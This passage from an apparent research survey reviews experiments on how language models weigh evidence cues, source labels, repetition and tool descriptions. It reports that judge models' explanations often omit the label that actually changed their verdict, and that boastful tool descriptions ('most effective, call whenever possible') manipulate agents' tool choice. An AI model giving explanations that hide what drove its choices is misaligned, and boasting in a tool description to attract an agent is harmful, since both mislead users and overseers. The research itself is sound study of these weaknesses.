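Zhang and colleagues used two layouts to test how the independence of reports affects models' choices. The first is a balanced design with eight conditions. The two messages always agree, and three things vary: whether they come from separate observations or one shared observation, whether both sources have a 7/8 record or both have a 4/8 record, and whether the evidence identifies its object fully or only in part. The second layout is a control in which two messengers each pass on one message, and only the number of original observations behind the messages changes. The table shows the effect of separate observations on each model's choices, in percentage points, along with the effects of event time and text order.

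| Model | Independence, eight conditions | Independence, control | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.7 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.3 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2 | 26.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

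The control suggests that GPT-6 Sol gives independence considerable weight, but an investigator who used only the eight conditions would conclude that it ignores independence. In those conditions, past records nearly determined its choices. Raising both records from 4/8 to 7/8 shifted its choices by 94.3 points. The effects of records and independence add up to the difference between conditions with good records and separate observations and conditions with poor records and a shared observation. That difference can't exceed 100 points, so independence could have added at most 5.7 points.

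Percentage-point effects therefore shouldn't be read as weights. In a logistic regression, the same coefficient of 1.8 on independence would raise a 29% chance of choosing a state to 71%, a gain of 42 points, but a 99.3% chance only to 99.9%, a gain of less than 1 point.

Even on the logistic scale, though, a single coefficient for independence doesn't fit GPT-6 Sol's choices. The published averages imply that separate observations raised its choice of the reported state by about 5.5 points when both sources had good records and lowered it by about 4 when both had poor ones. Some dependence on the records is reasonable. By the same calculation as before, two reports from 7/8 sources give odds of 16 to 1 if they are independent and 4 to 1 if both repeat one observation. Reports from 4/8 sources give even odds either way, so their independence should make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 showed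 roughly the opposite pattern, with an independence effect of about 36 points when records were good and 74 when they were poor. A weight on independence thus describes a model's choices under particular conditions, which the investigator should report with it.

Repetition alone also affected some models' choices. When one messenger passed on the same observation twice, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the reported state 17 points more often. GPT-6 Sol chose it 23 points less often, as if the repetition were suspicious.

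Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, provide an exact standard for how much independence should count. In their cases, two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, and as 1.70, 1.27 and 1 independent reports at correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the values for 0.3 and 0.6 almost exactly. At the same correlations, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted the three reports as 2.6 and 2.2, and GPT-6 Luna as 0.67 and 0.78. The two accurate models could reason before answering, while the other two ran with reasoning turned off, so the difference may not come from the models alone. The task is also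 a calculation, because the prompt states every quantity, and that is easier than working out from a group chat who copied whom.

A cue can also have too much influence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one news report and 76% after three identical reports from different outlets. When the researchers added a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini accepted none. Three reprints provide about as much evidence as one report, so acceptance should have returned to roughly 64%. The model may have taken the note as a warning about the story. The smaller phi4 accepted 21% after one report, 90% after three copies and 82% with the note, so the note had little influence on it.

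### When an event happened and where it appears

In these scenarios, a model's choice should depend on event time, not text order. If a report concerns 08:00, the trusted 10:00 record is more recent and should override it. A report about 12:00 may reflect a later change. Zhang and colleagues vary the time of the reported event separately from the order of the paragraphs. GPT-6 Sol's choices followed event time almost perfectly and did not depend on order. Qwen3.5-27B responded to both and favored whatever came last (a negative order effect). InternVL3.5-14B favored whatever came first, with an order effect of 39.4 points.

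Paragraph order had an average effect of −13.8 points on GPT-5.4, but the effect depended on the time the report was about. It was only −1.7 points for reports about 08:00, when the trusted record was more recent, and −26.0 points for reports about 12:00, when the model had to decide whether something had changed since the record.

When the researchers added a trusted record for 14:00 itself, every model in the table was right at least 96.8% of the time. So the models could follow the scenarios and instructions, and differed mainly in how they weighed unresolved evidence.

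### The same gap where one answer is wrong

Almost any choice about the binder is defensible because there is no answer key. Clinical trials allow a stricter test, because public registries show which papers come from the same trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a medical claim and a paper supporting it, such as the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. In one conversation, the model had to say which of two further papers came from an independent trial. In another, it saw only one added paper and had to judge the combined evidence.

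For all three drug claims in the original test, GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in 10 of 10 attempts. But it also counted a later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in 5 of 5 attempts for each claim. It did recognize exact repeats as duplicates, so the error was in how it treated new papers about the same patients. Three claims is a small sample, and repeated attempts at one claim are not separate evidence. The identification question was also easier in one respect, because it showed both papers side by side, which draws attention to their differences.

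A model may neglect the same kind of cue for different reasons in different subjects. *Trust, but Don't Verify* also examines impossible statistics. One source reports customer retention from a sample of 2,400 with a margin of error spanning 0.06 percentage points, when the span should be about 3.5. Asked to review that claim alone, all six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. For an impossible statistic about marketing, none did so more than 23% of the time. When the models had to combine four conflicting sources, adding impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, averaged over three subjects. The models mostly missed the marketing flaw, but they could recognize the retention flaw and often trusted the source more because of the numbers anyway.

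The gap also appears when the sign of unreliability is in the claim itself. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, had models check proposed answers in one set of trials and decide whether to use them in another. In logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected an invalid answer when checking it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. A proposed answer was also more persuasive if the model had already considered it likely. A source's influence can therefore vary from claim to claim even if its record stays the same.

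### Invented scenarios and written records

Zhang and colleagues' scenarios are tightly controlled, which makes the results easy to interpret but also makes the scenarios unlike most of what an agent reads. Eighty of the 500 scenarios use more natural wording, though these also come from the researchers rather than from real correspondence. In these, GPT-5.4's shift rose from 6.3 to 16.2 points, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at 100 and Qwen3.8-27B's at 0. The extreme results therefore seem stable, but the weaker effects may depend on phrasing.

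The models also ran under different conditions. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the models from commercial services used their providers' settings. A model that reasons can compare the two records before choosing a cabinet, even if nobody asks it to. This may explain some of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol.

The form of a record can change how much weight a model gives it. Li and colleagues gave nine models, including Qwen3.8-27B, the results of 64 coin tosses and then measured how far new tosses changed their estimates. Depending on the model, the results carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a list and 9 to 151 when presented as totals. When the models wrote out the counts before answering, both forms carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, close to the correct 64. A broker's record might likewise influence a model differently as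 a list of fifty checked figures than as "45 out of 50". A test that uses only one form can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of its presentation.

The benchmark also has no natural cue validities, because its designers chose how often good records, separate observations and late reports occur together, so a larger shift isn't necessarily better.

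## Checking what a model says and represents against what it does

Asking an agent how much a past record or an official-looking label counts, or reading its explanations, is not accurate enough to replace estimating its weights from its judgments, even though the estimate takes hundreds of cases. Todd's clinicians could not state their own weights accurately. Language models can do so to some extent, but their explanations often leave out a cue that changed their choice.

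### Asking for the weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the attribute a model named as most important with the one that best explained its choice. Four models, each with and without reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. For each model and type of option, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems. On 100 new problems, they multiplied each attribute's coefficient by the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice was the "driver".

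The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The researchers also asked the model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. These scores varied less than the named attributes across repeated and reordered prompts, but they matched the driver at almost the same rate, 61.3%.

The 61.0% figure partly reflects the regression's mistakes, because a model that gives a reason for its actual choice can't match the driver when the regression predicts the wrong option. Where the prediction was right, agreement may have been as high as 61.0 / 80.4 = 76%. But if the attribute levels were drawn evenly, picking at random among the attributes on which the chosen option was better would match the driver about 59% of the time for a model that always chose the option with more advantages, and about 77%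 of the time for a model that ignored the number of advantages. The match rate is therefore weak evidence that models know what drove their choices.

A more informative test used 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the driver. Removing the driver from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When a model's stated reason conflicts with the regression, an investigator should usually rely on the regression.

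Self-reports still contain some information. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate the choices of 100 fictional decision-makers, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each decision-maker had five randomly generated weights, which never appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated the weights each model used from its new choices, and asked it to state them in separate conversations. Stated and measured weights correlated 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the models' stated weights correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same measured weights, so common sense about such choices can't explain the result.

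Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for weights the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect or have merely learned to give accurate reports.

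The relevant figures for an ordinary agent are 0.46 and 0.40, so its stated weights account for about a fifth of the variance in its measured weights, or less. Newer models may do better. But to train an agent to report its weights, an investigator needs some decisions for which the right weights are already known, and has to measure the agent's choices to check whether the training worked.

### Explanations that leave out the label

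In Freedman and Toni's experiment, irrelevant attributes such as the thickness of a label's border hardly affected choices, so the models had little to leave out of their explanations. Studies of language models as judges provide a harder test. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with an invented author or date, and swapped the two labels while keeping the texts in place.

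GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. Labeling one story as written by a human and the other as written by a language model shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. The models' explanations cited qualities of the text, such as clarity or completeness, and none mentioned a label.

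*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It shares authors and several GPT-4o figures with the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication. Most explanations again omitted the label. The table shows selected results.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
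|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | date | answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | date | stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | date | answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | date | answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | education | stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ethnicity | answers | −3 | 46% |

Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity when it had almost no overall effect on its verdicts, and seldom mentioned education when it had a very large one. The 74-point shift for education means swapping the education labels changed the verdict on at least 74 of the 100 story pairs. Even if every mention of education occurred in those pairs, at most 18% of the explanations for them acknowledged the label.

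The shift is a difference between two percentages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. It gives the minimum number of changed verdicts, and the label may have changed some even when the shift is near zero. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found this pattern with labels in filenames, which had a small consistent effect on judges' scores but often had stronger effects specific to the context.

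A judge can reasonably follow a label in some cases, since a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date. An evaluator who relied on the models' explanations would have missed most of these effects. But the omissions don't show that the models were concealing anything, because the prompt asked for a brief explanation of why one response was better, which invites comments on the text. More elaborate prompting may not reduce these effects. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges shifted toward the side that a label favored even when one model had written both summaries, and one of the alternative prompting methods made the shift larger.

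### Encoding and readout

With open-weight models, an investigator can also examine what a model computes between the prompt and the answer. A language model splits a prompt into words and parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an internal state, for each one. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts some property from an internal state. The investigator trains it on some labeled examples and tests it on others. For the wheat agent, a probe might use the model's internal state just before it answers to predict which of two sources has the better record.

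Laubrock uses probes to divide the judge's side of the lens into two stages. *Encoding* turns the cues in a text into internal states, and *readout* turns those states into an answer. A model that doesn't use the broker's record may have failed to encode it, or may have encoded it but left it out of the judgment, which is a failure of readout.

In his test of authorship in German texts, he scored the answers of six open-weight models by how much more probable each model made the word for "AI" than the word for "human". To measure how well these scores separated the two kinds of text, he used *d'*, a measure of sensitivity. If the scores of AI texts and human texts form two bell curves of equal width, d' is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. He calculated it from the AUC, which here is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one:

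d' = √2 × z(AUC)

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A d' of 0 is chance performance, a d' of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a negative d' means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores. The table gives medians. The models answered the same plain prompt before and after post-training.

| Texts | Probes | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
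|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

For chat messages, the median probe ranked a random AI text above a random human one 83% of the time, while the median post-trained model did so 31% of the time.

Such gaps may instead arise because the model ranks the cases well but puts its yes-or-no threshold in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on judging whether something was valid, and found that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" already contained most of the information that probes detected. Correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 85% to 94% in an 8-billion-parameter one. An investigator should therefore check an agent's ratings or answer probabilities before concluding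 from its yes-or-no answers that it ignored a cue.

A wrong threshold can't explain a negative d', because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the texts. But a wrong threshold may be the main fault in larger models. In Laubrock's pilot work, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 14% of its own chat messages AI-written, although its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The models in the main study had 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their reversed rankings may not be typical of the strongest agents.

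### What post-training changes

Post-training lowered d' in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). A change of that size would lower a model's AUC from 0.50 to 0.41. The change was −0.29 when averaged over three prompt wordings, but d' fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

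After post-training, the models also used a fact stated in the prompt differently. If the prompt raises the share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" should rise by 2.77. They rose too little in the base models (0.18 to 1.40) and too much in five of the six post-trained models (3.67 to 10.93). Part of the increase is due to post-trained models giving more extreme log-odds in general.

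Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the answers of some base models did not. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised the answers' d' from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

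Laubrock suspected that the training examples caused the difference. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but he found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test this, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news texts. He trained some versions with correct labels and others with random ones.

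With correct labels, d' was 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. But on the chat messages it was −0.58, worse than the −0.21 with random labels. The correct examples had taught the model to rely on features that marked AI writing in the news but were misleading in the chats. A wheat agent trained on verified records from one market could have the same problem in another.

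The experiment shows that a small set of examples can determine how a model answers. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the original decline, so the experiment doesn't show that missing examples caused it.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probes is that they can decode information the model doesn't use. The investigator fits the probe to the correct answers, so it will pick up any useful trace in the internal states, including traces that have no effect on the model's output. Authorship was also easy to decode. On the chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73, higher than the median probe. A probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, reached 1.48. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model "knows" who wrote the text.

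The training study partly answers the objection. Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the base model and applied it to the chat messages. Its scores correlated 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct news labels, but only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. The first correlation was still 0.63 after he controlled for a word-based classifier. Fine-tuning had apparently made the answers depend on information already in the base model's states, even where that information was misleading. This shows that a model can learn to use the information, but not that it did so before fine-tuning.

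Changing the internal states gives more direct evidence about what affects an answer. In *activation patching*, the investigator runs two versions of a model on the same prompt, copies some internal states from one into the other and sees whether the answer changes. For the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d' of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Copying the base model's states for the text from halfway through the network into the fine-tuned version had little effect (d' was −0.11), but copying its states for the question that followed raised d' to 0.41.

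By that depth, the two versions differed in how the model used the text when processing the question. The division between encoding and readout is less clear in the earlier layers, where the states for the text carried part of the difference in Apertus. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed the encoding too.

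Patching can locate a difference between two versions of a model, but it doesn't show which computation produced the difference, because the states for the question already contain whatever earlier layers gathered from the text. It can also create combinations of states that neither version would produce. For example, copying the fine-tuned Apertus states for the question into the base model gave a d' of −0.42, far below that of either original model. Because patching compares two versions of a model, it also doesn't establish that either one uses the particular information a probe detected.

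*Steering* tests this more directly by shifting an internal state along the direction that separates AI texts from human ones. In 6 of 17 tests, the shift affected the answers more than shifts in control directions did, and in all six, a shift toward "AI" made the model favor "human". Laubrock cautions that this is not independent evidence, because he measured the direction at the position that produces the answer, where it would reflect the reversed answers anyway.

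*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) directly changes how much cues influence models, mostly in multiple-choice questions. It studies attention, which lets a model's state at one word draw on earlier words. The parts of attention that make models follow cues such as a suggested answer already existed before post-training. Swapping the attention in six middle layers between versions of a model from two stages of post-training moved each version most of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers. An investigator might reduce a cue's influence by weakening attention to it, but this would weaken correct cues as well as wrong ones. For example, an official crest would lose influence even in a market where crests are a valid cue.

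## How labels and descriptions sway the choice of sources and tools

Language models are more likely to accept a claim when told that it comes from a government agency or an expert, and one boastful sentence in a tool's description can make an agent use that tool several times as often. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure these effects well, but most don't show that the effects are mistakes, because the experimenters assigned the labels to the claims. A label unrelated to accuracy in such an experiment may still be a valid cue in the agent's work.

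### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on invented facts, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers created 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by changing one detail at a time about 373 fictional entities, such as people, places and products. For example, two tables might give different birth dates for the same person. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person, and asked the model which detail was right. They showed every pair in both orders.

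Their preference measure is the change in the model's probability for an answer when the sources appear:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% corrects for the model finding one of the two birth dates more plausible.

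All 13 models favored a table with a source over one without. When both had sources, 11 models ranked agencies and newspapers above private persons and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The ranking hardly changed when the models could also say that the question had no answer.

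The models' stated views of which source was more credible sometimes differed from the preferences they showed when choosing between facts. Schuster and colleagues compared these stated and behavioral preferences in 195 cases (15 contrasts between sources for each of 13 models). In 139 cases, the stated preference had the same direction and was stronger. In 38, the model significantly favored one source when choosing between facts and the other when rating credibility. For example, Gemma-3-27B favored younger people's tables but rated older people as more credible. In many of these reversals, a model whose choices were unusual gave ratings that agreed with the other models', so an investigator who only asked for ratings would overestimate how much the models agree.

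### Saying it twice

When one social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's conflicting table appeared once, all 13 models reversed their ranking and preferred the user's table. The second copy added no evidence but shifted the preference by 30 points on average.

When two different users agreed, the models responded mainly to how the prompt presented the agreement. Printing the same table twice, once under each user's name, moved the preference by 34 points, and again all the models sided with the users. When the table was printed once with both names in the header, the preference moved by only 6 points and the models still sided with the government. Both prompts report that two users agree, so the models should have responded to them the same way, regardless of how accurate agencies and users really are.

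An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore trained Gemma-3-4B to answer the same way with and without repetition. A frozen copy of the model answered the prompt without repetition. A second copy answered both versions, and the training penalized it for departing from the frozen copy's probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on the version with repetition and 0.2 on the version without. The researchers trained the model on examples with newspapers and private persons, then tested it on agencies and social media users.

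The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when an agency and a user disagreed. When the claim opposing the agency's had no stated source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the model's preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The method teaches the student the teacher's ranking of sources, including any errors in it, such as ranking newspapers too high.

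### Experts, friends and other models

An agent often learns what someone else has concluded without seeing their reasons. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence saying that one to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. They chose at random whether that answer was right or wrong, so the advice was uninformative whichever group it was attributed to. The table shows how often the models agreed with nine advisers who all gave the wrong answer.

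| Questions | Experts | Other models | Errors without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The last column gives the range across the four models. It is needed because a model that would have been wrong anyway also agrees with the wrong advisers. On reading comprehension, wrong advice from experts raised the error rate by about 25 points, while wrong advice from other models raised it by only about 5. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

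In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their answers to only 7% to 13% of the questions, but 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the expert. When the human was a friend, most changes were toward the other model.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far the advice moved the log-odds of an answer. On reading questions where all nine advisers were wrong, experts moved them by 7.97, other models by 3.70 and friends by 2.31. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who is right with probability p should move the log-odds by log(p / (1 − p)), and nine independent advisers nine times as far. Llama therefore responded as if experts were right 71% of the time, other models 60% and friends 56%.

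Seventy-one percent is not too much trust to place in an expert. The figure for other models seems low, since the tested models answered 88% to 90% of these questions correctly without advice. But language models often make the same errors. If nine models with 88% accuracy always agreed, they would count as one adviser and justify a shift of only 2.0, so 3.70 would be too much. The experiment can't show which label Llama overrated, because all the advisers were right half the time.

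### Citations that count against an answer

Newer models don't defer to every sign of authority. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked seven language models to choose the better of two answers, one of which had an invented citation attached (a book reference, web address or quotation). The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share for the answer without the citation when each answer carries the citation equally often.

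| Judge | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Chose uncited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 79% |

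GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with citations, but all five models from 2026 strongly avoided them. The benchmark that the researchers adapted always places the citation on the worse answer, so a model could get every answer right by choosing the one without a citation. GPT-6.1 Sol's 94% accuracy on that test would make it seem an excellent judge, but it was mostly choosing whichever answer had no citation.

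Lukassen and colleagues leave open whether avoiding these citations is a bias. The citations were fake and some were implausible, such as a remark about birds leaving the nest attributed to Nelson Mandela. A judge that recognizes a made-up source has a good reason to distrust the answer. A test that adds real citations to both better and worse answers could show whether the judges also penalize genuine evidence.

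The 2026 judges were less sensitive to popularity and reputation. The researchers measured the share of verdicts that changed when they added a cue, minus the share that changed when they repeated the same prompt. Claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer changed 1% to 6% of verdicts, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model and the better one to an older, weaker model also changed 1% to 6%, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such cues can regain influence when developers adapt a model. Perplexity Decider and Clef are versions of Qwen3.8-27B that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The claimed majority changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, respectively, but only 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

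### People's traits and motives

When the source is a person, an agent may also have information about their character. Lerman and Dover varied people's competence, integrity and benevolence and compared how language models and human participants treated them (*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, 2025). The study included more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about a thousand human participants, who decided, for instance, how much to lend a small business owner or whether to trust a babysitter (Hebrew University, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*, 2026).

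Both the models and the people favored those described as competent and honest. The models' decisions were more extreme, and the three traits explained much more of the variance in them than in the human decisions (a higher R_s, in lens model terms). Part of this difference may come from comparing one model with many people, since a regression that pools participants counts their disagreements as unexplained variance. The models also treated the traits more independently, while people tended to form one overall impression of someone as good or bad.

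Age, religion and gender affected some of the models' decisions even when all other details were identical, and these effects were more systematic than in people. One model sometimes rewarded a trait that another penalized. The study can't show who judged better, because the borrowers and babysitters were fictional.

Competent sources may still have reasons to mislead. Suppose the broker who publishes the wheat newsletter owns a large stock of wheat. A report that the port's silos are nearly empty would raise the price, so the agent should treat the broker's low figure of 41,000 tonnes more cautiously than it would a high one. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) calls sensitivity to such intentions and incentives the second pillar of learning from others, alongside attention to competence.

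In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that language models have a basic sensitivity to motives but apply it poorly in realistic settings. A summary of the paper by AI Paper Notes reports correlations with the study's benchmark of about 0.9 in controlled tests, but below 0.2 for sponsored content on YouTube. A prompt that drew attention to motives raised the YouTube correlation to 0.31. As in the study of nurses' risk judgments, a simplified written test may overestimate how well the judge uses the same cue in practice.

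### What a tool's description can do

An agent choosing between two tools typically sees only each tool's name, its developer's description of it and a list of the inputs it accepts. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool, edited one description, and counted how often the models used each copy correctly. They ran every case with the copies in both orders. The table gives the edited copy's usage divided by the original's.

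| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| most effective, call whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| developed by Google | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| trusted by over 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| trusted by over 10,000,000 users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Boasting worked on all ten models the researchers tested, and worked best on o4-mini, a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 also responded to claims of popularity, but a claim of ten million users swayed it no more than a claim of ten thousand. If it were using popularity as evidence of quality, the larger number should have counted for more. An investigator can run this kind of check without knowing how good any tool is.

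The order of the tools also had a large effect. When the two copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the one listed first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. This did not harm the user, because the copies were identical. Favoring the first tool could be sensible when a search engine has ranked the tools by relevance, but not when the list is alphabetical.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five real tools from an online marketplace. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They gave each model 100 requests per group and rotated the list so that each tool came first once for every request. They measured bias as the proportion of choices that would have to move to give all five tools, or all five list positions, equal shares. The models' average bias ranged from 25% to 37% for tools and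 from 17% to 50% for list positions.

This measure treats an equal split as ideal, which is fair to developers if their tools are equally good. But users gain nothing from variety, and tools that do the same job may differ in speed or reliability. An agent that chose the best of five tools every time would score 80%, the maximum bias. The scores therefore show that the models chose unevenly, but not that users got worse tools.

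The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. The models that simulated survey respondents likewise favored attributes close in meaning to the question. Similarity helps an agent find a tool that can do the job, but it is little help in choosing the best of five suitable tools. Seven features together accounted for less than 40% of the variance in the tools' shares. With 50 tools, seven irrelevant features would account for about 14% by chance.

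Changing the text confirmed that descriptions matter. Scrambling the descriptions of tools and inputs shifted 45% of Gemini's choices, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Scrambling names had smaller and less consistent effects. Familiarity also mattered. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on text full of details about one tool, the tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the tool itself was no better.

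### Brands in real search results

In practice, brands differ in what they sell as well as in reputation. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared websites by pairing results that met the same requirements of a request and measuring how often the model selected each when it appeared at the same place in the list. All 12 models favored Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points over an average shopping site. Ten favored Booking.com, but half avoided Expedia.

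The researchers then paired a result that met an additional requirement with one that didn't, and looked at the cases in which the model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favored site and the better one from a disfavored site, the median model selected the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time.

The site's name may not explain all of this gap, because the results could also have differed in ways that the listed requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions or better reviews. The researchers identified the favored sites from selections in the same searches, so any such advantage would have contributed to both measurements. A better-controlled test kept two results' titles and text but swapped the websites shown with them. Showing a favored site instead of a disfavored one raised a product's chance of selection by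 19 to 65 percentage points, a hotel's by 3 to 24 and a paper's by 9 to 21.

Some of this influence may come from reasonable guesses about missing facts. When a product page omitted the price, some models reasoned that the favored retailer was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced Tulu-3-8B's rate of selecting the favored retailer from 88% to 59%, so assumptions about price explained much of its preference. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell only from 96% to 94%. Any differences in delivery or returns between the retailers would have to matter a great deal to justify 94%.

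*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that preferences for real sources can completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to prevent this. It takes no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

### Valid in the world, uninformative in the experiment

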